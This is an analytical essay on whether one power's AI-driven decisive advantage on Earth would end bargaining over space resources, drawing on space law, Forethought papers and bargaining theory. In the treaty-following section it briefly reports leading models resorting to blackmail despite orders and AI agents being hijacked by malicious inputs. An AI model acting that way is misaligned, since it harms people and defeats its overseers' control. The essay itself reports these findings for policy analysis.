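# Whether decisive power on Earth would close the window for negotiating over space resources

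## The question, the rules for space today and what a decisive advantage means

Space resources are the materials and energy beyond Earth, such as water ice near the Moon's south pole, metals in the asteroids, and nearly all of the Sun's light. Nobody yet mines or manufactures there on a significant scale. Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect that to change, perhaps suddenly, and want governments to agree beforehand on who may take what.

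Suppose two great powers both have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Neither has a mine or a factory in space, but one is pulling ahead on Earth. Its factories multiply faster, its weapons improve faster, and each year the other is less able to resist. How long do the two have to agree on the Moon, the asteroids and the Sun's energy? They may have until someone starts building in space in earnest, which could take years. Or their time may run out earlier, when the leader no longer needs the other's consent.

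The negotiation window is the period in which at least two parties can still gain from a binding agreement on space resources and can refuse a bad one. People disagree about what closes it.

### What the law now allows

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows every state to explore and use outer space, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Under Article II, no state may make any part of outer space its national property by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or using it, so building a base on the Moon gives a state no title to the ground. But the treaty has no express rule on who owns resources such as ice once they have been extracted. According to an essay in The Space Review, the majority view is that nobody, including private companies, can own a celestial body, but opinion is split over the resources inside it. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in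 outer space*, argues that Article II's ban exists to prevent conflict between rival territorial claims and does not extend to the exploitation of minerals, water and other non-living matter.

The United States wrote the permissive reading into law in 2015, with an act that provides for American citizens and companies to hold private property rights in space (80,000 Hours, *Space governance*). Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates now also recognise rights to extracted resources, according to the Belfer Center's *The New Space Race*. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for civil space exploration that the United States launched in 2020, rest on the same reading, that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). China and Russia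 are gathering partners for their own lunar station.

The legality of space mining remains unsettled despite the seventy-seven signatures. *Space Mining in Practice*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), calls it still "highly controversial among states and experts alike". At the 2025 session of the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), some states called the national mining laws incompatible with Article II and others defended them, according to the National Space Society, an advocacy group (NSS, 2025). *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that on 24 September 2026 the committee's working group on space resources held the first of six meetings planned before April 2027, and that it had before it a consolidated draft of non-binding principles that states could still revise. Under the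 five-year plan on UNOOSA's page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group should finish the principles in 2027, after which the General Assembly may adopt them.

These rules settle little for the two powers in the example. Neither may annex the Moon, but each can make a respectable legal case for mining as much of it as its machines can handle, and no rule sets anyone's share. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would raise the question of whether using most of a star's light counts as appropriating it, which the drafters of the 1967 treaty had little reason to consider. The treaty also has no enforcement body, so compliance depends on states that can penalize one another, and therefore on how power is spread among them.

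### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for the extreme case, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination.

The country with the largest economy or the best navy does not have a decisive advantage if its rivals can still deter an attack, or if the rest of the world could combine to stop it. The definition concerns only what the holder could do. Bostrom asks separately when such an actor would go on to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. His rough historical parallel is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. No such order came about, but the United States might have been able to impose one, either by threatening to destroy every rival nuclear programme or by using its arsenal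 as a bargaining chip for a strong world government.

Bostrom's definition does not specify where a decisive advantage must be won. A power might win it by mining asteroids or with nothing in space except satellites. A terrestrial decisive advantage is one won with resources on Earth, before any large industry exists in space. The worry that the negotiating window will close early depends on such an advantage being possible. This raises the question of how one power's lead could grow so large when several states have nuclear weapons and no economy is close to outweighing all the others combined.

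### The intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the account of rapid change that most directly concerns space. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The paper measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could do equivalent work. On the trends of early 2025, this was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models rose about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency with which models used it rose about tenfold. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI does as much as all human researchers together, the total begins to grow at the pace of AI research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will likely reach this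 point within two decades, and possibly within a few years.

Progress may also speed up because AI systems can work on AI, and better systems can then make still better ones without any more hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop. It sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, over many doublings. Otherwise, the burst of improvement dies away. They give roughly even odds that the loop would sustain itself, but their wider argument does not depend on it.

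Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, in which AI training runs have stopped growing and no feedback loop appears, total effort rises ten-million-fold.

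They need a margin that wide because research takes more than thinking. Experiments take time, laboratories cost money, and a drug trial does not finish sooner because more minds are working on it. They accept that this would slow research down, but reply that abundant thinking would also allow much better experiments, heavier use of simulation and fuller use of old data. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They expect the speed-up to be uneven, greatest in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation and least where experiments are slow or expensive. Mining in a vacuum, hundreds of millions of kilometres from the nearest workshop, seems to be one of the slow fields.

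The industrial explosion is the physical counterpart. Today, machines still need people to run, repair and build them, so adding machines without adding workers soon yields little extra output. If AI can replace human guidance and robots can replace manual labour, that limit disappears. Machines would mine the ore, make the parts, assemble the robots and build more factories and power stations, so the industrial base would grow by copying itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to start fairly gradually, since people would have to help build the first capable robots, and to become very fast later, with output doubling every few years or even months. More factories would also mean more chips and electricity for AI, so each explosion would speed up the other.

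Even without leaving Earth, a country that saves more of its output, or cares less about environmental damage, could expand its industry faster than its rivals. The two authors warn that if authoritarian states did so, power might shift, "perhaps decisively", away from democracies. They add that where the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger. Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, has modelled this mechanism in detail.

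### Why space governance is on the list

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the hardest consequences of such a period "grand challenges", meaning developments whose handling would significantly affect the value of present and future life. These include AI takeover, new weapons, the concentration of power, the moral status of digital minds and space governance. They give two reasons for including space governance.

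One concerns the Solar System. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output (the paper says two-billionths, which is about four times too high), and materials that are scarce here are far more abundant elsewhere. If growth continues, industry off Earth could eventually become much larger than industry on it. The paper compares this to Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology, and remains powerful today largely because of the land it took. A country or company that reached space resources first could likewise turn a temporary technical lead into a lasting material one. It might come to dominate everyone else without using force or making anyone poorer in absolute terms. Existing rules and habits would have trouble with a case where nobody is made poorer, since there may be no injury that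 others would feel obliged to act on.

The other reason is settlement beyond the Solar System. Small probes carrying self-replicating machinery might reach other stars soon after industry in space begins. Sending out ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack. If they are right on both counts, the first division of the stars could be permanent. This argument is far more speculative than the one about the Solar System, but it greatly raises the stakes of whether the powers on Earth reach a bargain, and on what terms.

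They think law could achieve only a modest amount against a powerful claimant. If a grab for exclusive control plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene "while they were still able to". Because a rule supported by the threat of intervention lasts only as long as the threat does, the authors want robust agreements in place "far enough in advance". They do not say when it would be too late.

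### Physical lag and the hope attached to it

Some people find the slowness of space activity reassuring. Even a superbly designed machine has to launch, travel, land, unpack and start work. A trip to Mars takes more than half a year by the usual routes, and good launch opportunities come only about every 26 months. The Japanese probe Hayabusa2 took six years to bring back a few grams of the asteroid Ryugu. The slowest part comes after arrival, because off-world industry, meaning mining, manufacturing and energy collection that can grow mostly from materials found beyond Earth, would start small and have to copy itself many times before it affected the balance of power. These delays make up the physical lag, which is the time that launch, travel, construction and replication would take even with very advanced AI.

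Judging by present plans, the world is still early in this process. The Belfer Center puts the first crewed landing of the American Artemis programme in early 2028 and a Chinese lunar base in the mid-2030s. 80,000 Hours describes two ways expansion could go after that. Self-sustaining settlements could spread gradually, over a century or longer, or an "explosive" release of self-replicating probes might settle most of the places anyone will ever settle, which would be difficult to reverse.

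The hope is that if factories in space take years to build, states will have time to let the AI transition run its course on Earth, see who has what, and negotiate over the rest of the Solar System before anyone has taken it.

How reassuring this is depends partly on how fast diplomacy moves. The UN working group agreed its plan in 2022 and hopes to finish in 2027, after five years' work on a non-binding text. A technological explosion would pack more events into the same time. In a thought experiment by MacAskill and Moorhouse, the events of the last century happen ten times as fast, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. But they also expect AI to help diplomats by brokering deals, checking compliance and perhaps enforcing treaties that no state would trust today.

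But the hope also depends on an assumption about Earth, namely that both powers will still be able to bargain when the years of building are nearly over. There are four views on whether that assumption holds or matters. The first is that the window closes as soon as one actor wins a decisive advantage on Earth, so delays in space don't extend it. The second is that space assets are the lasting source of advantage, so the time to bargain runs until someone secures them. The third is that control of launch and orbit is decisive, because whoever has it can keep everyone else on the ground. The fourth is that even a dominant power would still choose to negotiate, so an agreement could come after the contest on Earth was over.

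## Why a decisive lead could end bargaining over space

A party's fallback position, also called the disagreement point in bargaining theory, is what it ends up with if it refuses a deal. If a house sale falls through, the seller still has the house, and the buyer still has the money and can look elsewhere. They can agree on a price only if it leaves both better off than walking away.

A decisive strategic advantage on Earth would upset this balance. Suppose the United States could disarm or overrule China without losing much. If negotiations over the asteroids failed, the United States could then take all of them, and China would get only what the Americans chose to leave. China could still refuse to sign a bad treaty, but the United States would lose nothing if it did.

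On the Earth-first view, the negotiation window closes once one power has a decisive lead on Earth, and the time it takes to reach space resources doesn't help the weaker power. A leader that can prevent everyone else from building launch sites could take thirty years to reach the asteroid belt and still arrive first.

Bargaining may also become harder well before anyone wins, because much of the reason to make a deal is that neither side knows who will win.

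### A treaty as insurance

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Such deals could be lost if people follow the usual advice to put off permanent decisions until after an intelligence explosion, when they will know more and will have had time to reflect. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while the house is standing, but once lightning has struck it, the insurer has no reason to sell one.

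In the paper's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today, and each has a 50% chance of winning a decisive advantage if they make no deal. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A guaranteed 100 units is therefore as good as the gamble, because it is two factors of ten above the worst outcome and two below the best. A treaty that split the total evenly would guarantee each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. The two powers would fix the division in advance and install automated systems to monitor and enforce it.

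Forethought measures the gains from a treaty over space resources by subtracting the smallest share each side would accept from the total. When the two sides are equally likely to win, 98% of the total is left to divide. That figure falls to 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, to 37% when the chance is 95%, and to 9% when it is 99%. At 99%, the favourite would insist on at least 91% of the total, while the other side would settle for about 0.01%.

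*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power among the tasks that people cannot leave to a well-behaved superintelligence later, because somebody may already hold decisive power by the time it exists.

### How the range of acceptable deals narrows

A simpler example shows how the narrowing works. Two powers contest all the resources of space, and each values a share x at the square root of x, so that a quarter of space is worth half as much as the whole. Without a deal, the first power wins everything with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. For now, the example assumes that conflict does no damage.

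The first power values refusing a deal at p, since it has a chance p of getting the whole, which is worth 1. It will accept a share x only if √x is at least p, so x must be at least p². The second power would receive the remaining 1 − x and values refusing at 1 − p. It will accept only if √(1 − x) is at least 1 − p, so x can be at most 1 − (1 − p)². Both powers gain from any share x between these limits, which are 2p(1 − p) apart.

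| First power's chance of winning | Least it will accept | Most the second will concede | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 70% | 49% | 91% | 42 points |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | 18 points |
| 99% | 98.01% | 99.99% | about 2 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | none |

When the favourite has a 90% chance of winning, almost two-thirds of the original bargaining range has gone. How quickly the range shrinks depends on how the powers value resources. In the Forethought example, where extra resources lose their value faster, 60% of the total is still available at the same odds. In both calculations, the range reaches zero when the outcome is certain.

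A narrow bargaining range can still matter a lot to the weaker side. One percent of the Sun's output is roughly twenty million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a power with a 1% chance of winning should be delighted with a guaranteed 1% share. The favourite has much less to gain, because trading a 99% chance of winning for a guaranteed 99% share would raise the value of its prospects by only half a percent. A little suspicion of the other side, or a fear that the treaty would slow its own progress, could easily outweigh that gain.

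The weaker power might prefer to wait, hoping the odds will move back in its favour. Suppose the favourite's chance is now 80%, and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 60% or 100%. The bargaining range is 32 points wide today. Next year it will be either 48 points or zero, an average of 24. Forethought proves more generally that if both sides use all the information they have, today's odds are already the average of tomorrow's possible odds, and the gains from a deal shrink on average as news arrives. The favourite may still want to hold out, since its fallback improves on average with time, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

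All this assumes that the two powers agree on the odds. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each wants at least 49% and a deal is just possible. At 80%, each wants at least 64% and no treaty can satisfy both. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why such disagreements can persist despite diplomacy. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements, and revealing the war plan might have ruined it. A state with a secret lead in AI would face a similar choice, because evidence of its lead might also help rivals copy or sabotage its work.

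The insurance argument also works only if the first share of space is worth more than the last. Someone who wants to create as many flourishing lives as possible might value the thousandth star system as much as the first. A power that values resources in this linear way would find a guaranteed 60% of space and a 60% chance of all of it equally good, so insurance is worthless to it. If both powers value resources this way, the first will accept any share of at least p and the second will concede any share of at most p. The only split both will accept is then exactly p, and neither gains from it.

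The cost of conflict can reopen the range. Fearon asks why rational states fight when both could save the cost of a war by agreeing on its likely result. In his example, two players must divide $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, if war costs the two sides shares a and b, and both value shares linearly, the range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is the sum of the two costs, whatever the odds, unless one end would fall below zero or above one. Fearon also notes that if both sides dislike risk, a range exists even when war costs nothing, as in the square-root example.

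This result shows a gap in the Earth-first view, because even a power that is certain to win would give up some resources to avoid a destructive fight. In the square-root example, if conflict would destroy 5% of the value of victory, a certain winner would accept as little as 90.25% of space. *Freeing Thucydides*, an online essay on AI and war, makes the same point about powers that are almost sure to win, and dominant powers in the past have sometimes settled for less than they could take. The window therefore closes only if the leader can also win with little loss. A country facing a thousand nuclear warheads might be sure of eventual victory and still give up a lot to avoid the war. A decisive advantage would end bargaining with such an opponent only if it let the leader neutralize those warheads, or make them irrelevant, with little loss to itself.

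### Private wagers on sunlight and stars

A treaty between great powers settles how they divide the total. Forethought also describes deals that individuals might make about how large the total will be and what is worth doing with it.

Suppose there is an even chance that governments will one day auction permits to capture sunlight. If they do, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units of wealth, and if they do not, each will have 10. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob, like the great powers, cares about orders of magnitude. Annie in effect sells Bob insurance by agreeing to pay him 8 units if the auction does not happen, in return for 30 if it does. Her expected wealth rises from 55 units to 66. Bob valued his original prospects as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and he values his new ones as much as a guaranteed 35.5.

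The other kind of deal concerns moral knowledge. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true, in which case each unit of resources could do a hundred times as much good. Ben does not care whether it is true. Each will have 50 units either way. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory proves true, in return for 6 of hers if it does not. Both expect to gain, Ava far more than Ben. They might appoint a future AI model to judge the question, and agree in advance on the model's developer, the wording of the question and the date. But Ava cannot get more than Ben owns, so trading with one partner of equal wealth can at most double her resources if the theory is true. The same limit would apply to two great powers of similar size.

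Whether courts could enforce these wagers depends on how governments hand out space resources. If governments hold auctions, the parties can put money in escrow now, and the winner of the wager can use it to bid. Radio spectrum is a precedent for such auctions. People ridiculed the first serious proposal to auction it, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million. If governments instead gave every citizen a certificate for a fraction of some stars, most of the wealth would arrive after the wager, too late to put in escrow. In most common-law countries, people generally cannot sign away income from a contract that has not yet been made. If the law forbade any trade in space resources, people could exchange only political influence over how those resources are used.

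These wagers also depend on the contest between states. A certificate for a star is worth only as much as the issuing government's ability to protect the claim, and a government that loses everything to a rival will not be able to protect it.

### Reasons not to settle early

The main objection, according to Forethought, is that people may sign away enormous future wealth before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. The paper suggests that society could require people to show they understand a deal before making it, let a later AI model cancel deals that were plainly foolish at the time, or stop anyone from staking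 more than perhaps 10% of their eventual claim.

Great powers could protect themselves by signing for a limited time. A space treaty might cover only the resources likely to be useful within twenty years, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty. Forethought sees two weaknesses in this: new terms would reflect the balance of power at renewal, and both sides might race to be stronger by then. These weaknesses are serious if the Earth-first view is right, because a treaty that expired after one side had won would leave the loser unprotected when it most needed protection.

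Another objection is that two lasting powers may be worse than one. Forethought favours an agreement partly because a lone autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone and leave no way out, whereas two systems could trade and be compared with each other. A commenter called OscarD gave more weight to the costs in the discussion under *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), the forum post announcing the paper. Rivalry that continued into space could bring wars and threats, and both sides could use up shared resources in the rush to claim them. OscarD would rather see the United States and China build one superintelligence together that gives some weight to each side's values. Compromises would be easier within one system than between two, and the system could enforce the agreement that created it.

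Michael Dickens replied that two governments able to cooperate on superintelligence should agree not to build it until there is broad consensus on how to do so safely. Owen Cotton-Barratt wondered whether a deal needed detailed terms, or whether the parties could write down only general principles and trust wiser people or machines to apply them fairly later.

These proposals still require an early agreement. OscarD's joint system would have to exist before either country won with its own system. Cotton-Barratt's approach would avoid a foolish division of the asteroids, but it relies on interpreters whom both sides can still trust after the balance of power changes. A dominant power could appoint its own interpreters.

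### The commitment problem

On the Earth-first view, a power with a decisive advantage has no reason to sign a new treaty, because it can take everything without one. The difficulty with this view is that the same power would have no reason to keep an old treaty either, since a power that can't be punished for refusing a deal can't be punished for breaking one.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often enforce promises by punishing anyone who cheats, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate, and neither could a power that lost everything through one broken treaty.

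This problem can lead to war even while both sides are keeping the treaty. Fearon considers a rising state and a declining one that understand each other perfectly and would both prefer to avoid war. The rising state would like to promise moderation, but both know it will demand more once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack first, even if it expects a worse peace later rather than an invasion. Germany's leaders had a similar worry about Russia in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it would keep that promise once its army had grown. Fearon doubts that this worry alone caused the war, though it made Germany's leaders more willing to risk one.

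In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that whether bargaining succeeds depends on how fast power shifts. To prevent an attack, the rising state must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could gain by fighting now. It has to deliver part of this later, when it will be strong enough to refuse. If power shifts between one round of bargaining and the next by more than the gains from peace, no believable offer is large enough. In Powell's simplest model, if war destroys 20% of what the states are fighting over and both care about the future almost as much as the present, bargaining fails once the rising state's chance of victory jumps by more than 25 percentage points between rounds. If war destroys only 10%, a jump of just over 11 points is enough.

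An industrial explosion could produce such jumps, because the leader's output might double every few months while diplomats met once a year. Slower change would be less likely to cause a war, but it might not save the treaty. Powell describes an earlier result of Fearon's about states bargaining over territory that adds to military strength. If each small concession shifts the balance only slightly, the states never fight. The stronger side makes one demand after another, and the weaker side gives way each time. A space treaty could disappear the same way, through a series of revisions that the weaker side signed.

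The law article *Treaty-Following AI* raises the same worry about promises to share the benefits of AI. Countries that are behind may expect the leading country to break these promises as the gap widens. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* links the risk of conflict among advanced AI systems to the lack of reliable ways to ensure that peaceful agreements are kept.

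There is little point in hurrying to sign a space treaty before one side gains a decisive advantage if nothing can bind the winner afterward, because the loser will depend on the winner's goodwill with or without a treaty. If an enforcement system could bind the winner, it must be working before that advantage arrives. Two rivals would need longer to build and test such a system than to sign a treaty, so the deadline would be earlier than the Earth-first view suggests.

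### Making an early deal hold

One approach is for both powers to grow in step and watch each other closely. Forethought thinks this could work if each could see the other's capabilities, if no single act of cheating could be decisive, and if both cared enough about the future. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons similarly relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that both countries would remain vulnerable and neither would be tempted to strike. The United States withdrew from it in 2002, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Verification would be harder with AI because an improved algorithm cannot be seen from orbit the way a missile silo can. Forethought concedes that a country might quietly gather the technologies it needed to break away.

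AI might also let states make binding commitments. A government could give an AI system the power to retaliate against cheating and order it to do so even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was a crude version of this, designed to launch a nuclear counterattack if the country's leaders had been killed. An AI version could match its response to the size of the offence. Under another of Forethought's proposals, a government would install systems that damaged its own country if it broke the treaty.

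*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a milder approach, in which AI agents obey their government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. If such agents ran much of a state's economy and armed forces, the state would find it hard to break the treaty, and inspectors would need to see fewer of its secrets. *Law-Following AI 3* suggests that agreements made before AGI could cover the settlement of space, and warns that AI agents willing to break the law would undermine those agreements.

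The technology for this is not yet dependable. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that attackers can hijack AI agents with malicious inputs, and that in tests several leading models resorted to blackmail despite direct orders not to. A dishonest government could also show inspectors a million obedient agents while keeping a thousand others in a secret data centre. The rival has to verify both that the agents it is shown follow the treaty and that no others exist, which again means finding hidden computers.

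The most ambitious proposals would create an authority that could enforce a deal between rival powers. Forethought imagines the United States and China jointly building an impartial military under AI control, strong enough to punish either of them. In the past, each side would have tried to capture any body that powerful, but an AI system designed by both might resist capture better. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that the rivals' AI systems could train a successor together, or that the powers could hold its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) in joint custody. The essay admits that inspecting a model's weights does not reveal how it will act and that one side could subtly sabotage the training, but argues that the parties need only enough verification to make a deal better than the alternative.

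How confident a power must be that a treaty would hold before signing it depends on what the power would lose if the treaty failed. In the square-root example with even odds, a guaranteed half of space is worth about 0.71 to each power, against 0.5 for the gamble. If a failed treaty only returned both sides to the same gamble, even a small chance of success would make signing worthwhile. But if a power slowed down while its rival cheated, its chance of winning might fall from 50% to 20%. It would then need to be at least 59% confident that the treaty would hold. If it valued resources linearly, it would need to be completely confident.

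Forethought is unsure whether any of these mechanisms would work, though it is more hopeful than not, and adds that leaders may find the best of them too strange to try. Timing is the greater worry. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that one actor may win a decisive advantage while others are still learning to build and trust the enforcers. One reader objected that the essay gives no reason to expect AI to improve cooperation faster than it increases the danger of someone taking everything. The objection has force because the same progress that makes an AI enforcer possible also strengthens the leader, who can use that strength without anyone's agreement.

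A power could also hand over part of what it offers in advance, so that less depends on promises. Fearon observes that a rising state may have reason to give away some sources of its strength if this prevents an attack. Under a former European custom called "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. In space there is almost nothing to hand over yet, and a certificate for half the asteroid belt would be another promise. The assets that could protect the weaker side are on Earth: advanced chips, power stations, copies of the best AI models, or a share in the control of a joint project.

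Transfers like these raise the commitment problem again, this time for the side making the transfer. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to extract more. The two countries then fought a war that both wanted to avoid. The leader in AI might similarly fear that a rival would use transferred chips to overtake it. The transfer would have to be large enough to prevent the leader from becoming dominant, but not so large that the rival became dominant instead. A bargain that reliably protected the weaker power's share of space would therefore consist mostly of terms about computers, factories and weapons on Earth.

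## How one actor could gain a decisive lead without leaving Earth

In an online exchange about space governance, Tom Davidson of Forethought guessed that output on Earth could grow by so many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) that one actor would gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space. Davidson added that the guess might be wrong. If it is right, it is unclear how much a later contest over the Solar System could change.

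In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world by producing nearly everything, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative and tentative.

### Why the larger economy pulls away

When two economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and it would still be so after a century of equal growth.

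An industrial explosion would change this. Davidson expects that once output can buy robot labour that produces more output, growth will become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate will keep rising.

Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and tentatively judged most of them unlikely to settle the matter. It concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The rest of the argument about one country outgrowing the others assumes that AI would cause explosive growth.

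Davidson illustrates superexponential growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time since then, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40, and that the leader is growing at 3% a year. The rest must then be growing at 2%. After about 17 years the leader has 120 units and the rest 60, so the ratio has risen from 1.5 to 1 to 2 to 1. After 25 years it is 3 to 1. It passes 10 to 1 after about 31.5 years and reaches 99 to 1 only 20 months later. Soon after that, the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so it can describe growth only until some physical limit slows it.

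A footnote in the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* reaches a similar result by expressing the leader's advantage in years. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage at which output doubles every two years, and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

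In the 60/40 example, the balance of power shifts so slowly for a quarter of a century that diplomats might see little risk in putting off a treaty on space, but most of the change comes in the last few years. If the leader began by growing 30% a year instead of 3%, the whole sequence would be shorter, and going from a 10-to-1 lead to a 99-to-1 lead would take two months. No invasion or broken treaty would mark the moment when the rest of the world lost its ability to refuse a bad deal.

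### Trade and the need for a majority

Countries trade, and trading partners grow together, but the equation treats each country as a closed economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else had the same AI and kept trading, the others would form an economy three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than 50% of world output to outgrow everyone else.

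Davidson doubts that the United States could reach 50% of world output by striking favourable bargains with one country after another. It would have a poor fallback position, because its share would shrink towards zero if the others refused. An obvious and fair-seeming deal is also available, in which everyone's share stays the same. A hundred years of trade have not given the United States a majority of world output.

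A country that led in AI might gain decisive power on Earth by outproducing the rest of the world. Davidson cites Britain as a precedent, since its share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If AI multiplied American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, that ratio would become eight to three, and the United States would produce a little over 70% of world output. The same calculation would give China two-thirds.

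The comparison with Britain shows only that a technological lead can greatly change countries' shares of world output. Britain's share rose by only seven percentage points over four centuries, more than half of them before the industrial revolution. The American share would have to rise by nearly fifty points. Britain also could not dominate everybody else with its 8% of world output.

An alliance could reach a majority sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States has about 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together they have 50.5%, a majority they would lose if Australia left.

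### How much the leader would have to grow

Passing 50% only puts an actor on a path to dominance. The equation determines how much further it must go. Under this equation, one divided by a country's output falls by the same amount each year for every country, so the difference between the leader's figure and the figure for the rest never changes.

Let the leader start with output A and the rest with B, and let r be the starting ratio A/B. Suppose the leader has grown G-fold by the time it is R times as large as the rest. Its output is then GA, and the rest's is GA/R. Since the difference has not changed,

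R/(GA) − 1/(GA) = 1/B − 1/A

Multiplying both sides by GA gives R − 1 = G(r − 1), so

G = (R − 1)/(r − 1)

A leader that starts at 60/40 has r = 1.5. To reach 99 to 1, it must grow by a factor of 98/0.5 = 196, or between seven and eight doublings.

| Leader's starting share | Growth needed to reach 10 to 1 | Growth needed to reach 99 to 1 | Growth of the rest by the time of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
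| 50.5% | about 446-fold | 4,851-fold | about 50-fold |
| 60% | 18-fold | 196-fold | 3-fold |
| 70% | 6.75-fold | 73.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 90% | 1.125-fold | 12.25-fold | 1.1-fold |

A bare majority is much less useful than a comfortable one. The alliance with 50.5% would have to grow nearly 25 times as much as a country with 60% to reach the same ratio, and its members would have to stay together throughout. If AI had already raised one country's share to 90%, that country would need to expand only another twelvefold, which would be far easier to fit on Earth than a 5,000-fold expansion.

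The results also depend on how much faster an economy grows as it gets larger. Davidson's equation makes the growth rate proportional to output. If it were proportional only to the square root of output, so that an economy four times as large grew twice as fast, a 60/40 leader would need to grow about 1,590-fold to reach 99 to 1, and about 93-fold to reach 10 to 1. If size did not affect the growth rate, the leader's share would stay at 60%. Nobody knows which of these an automated economy would resemble, so the 196-fold figure is only an illustration.

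### Which ratio would be decisive

If a leader produced ten times as much as the rest of the world combined, it could match their entire output with a tenth of its own. If both sides devoted the same fraction of output to their armed forces, the leader would outspend the others ten to one. At 99 to 1, it could match their entire output with about a hundredth of its own. Even a 10 to 1 lead seems large enough to win most contests that depend on building more of something, including a race to put factories on the Moon.

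But a small share of a very large economy can pay for a great deal. In the 60/40 example, by the time the leader's economy is 99 times as large as the rest of the world's, the rest of the world has nearly tripled its output and produces more than the entire world did at the start. Countries that rich could launch rockets and mine asteroids. A leader that wanted all of space would still have to get there first or stop them from going.

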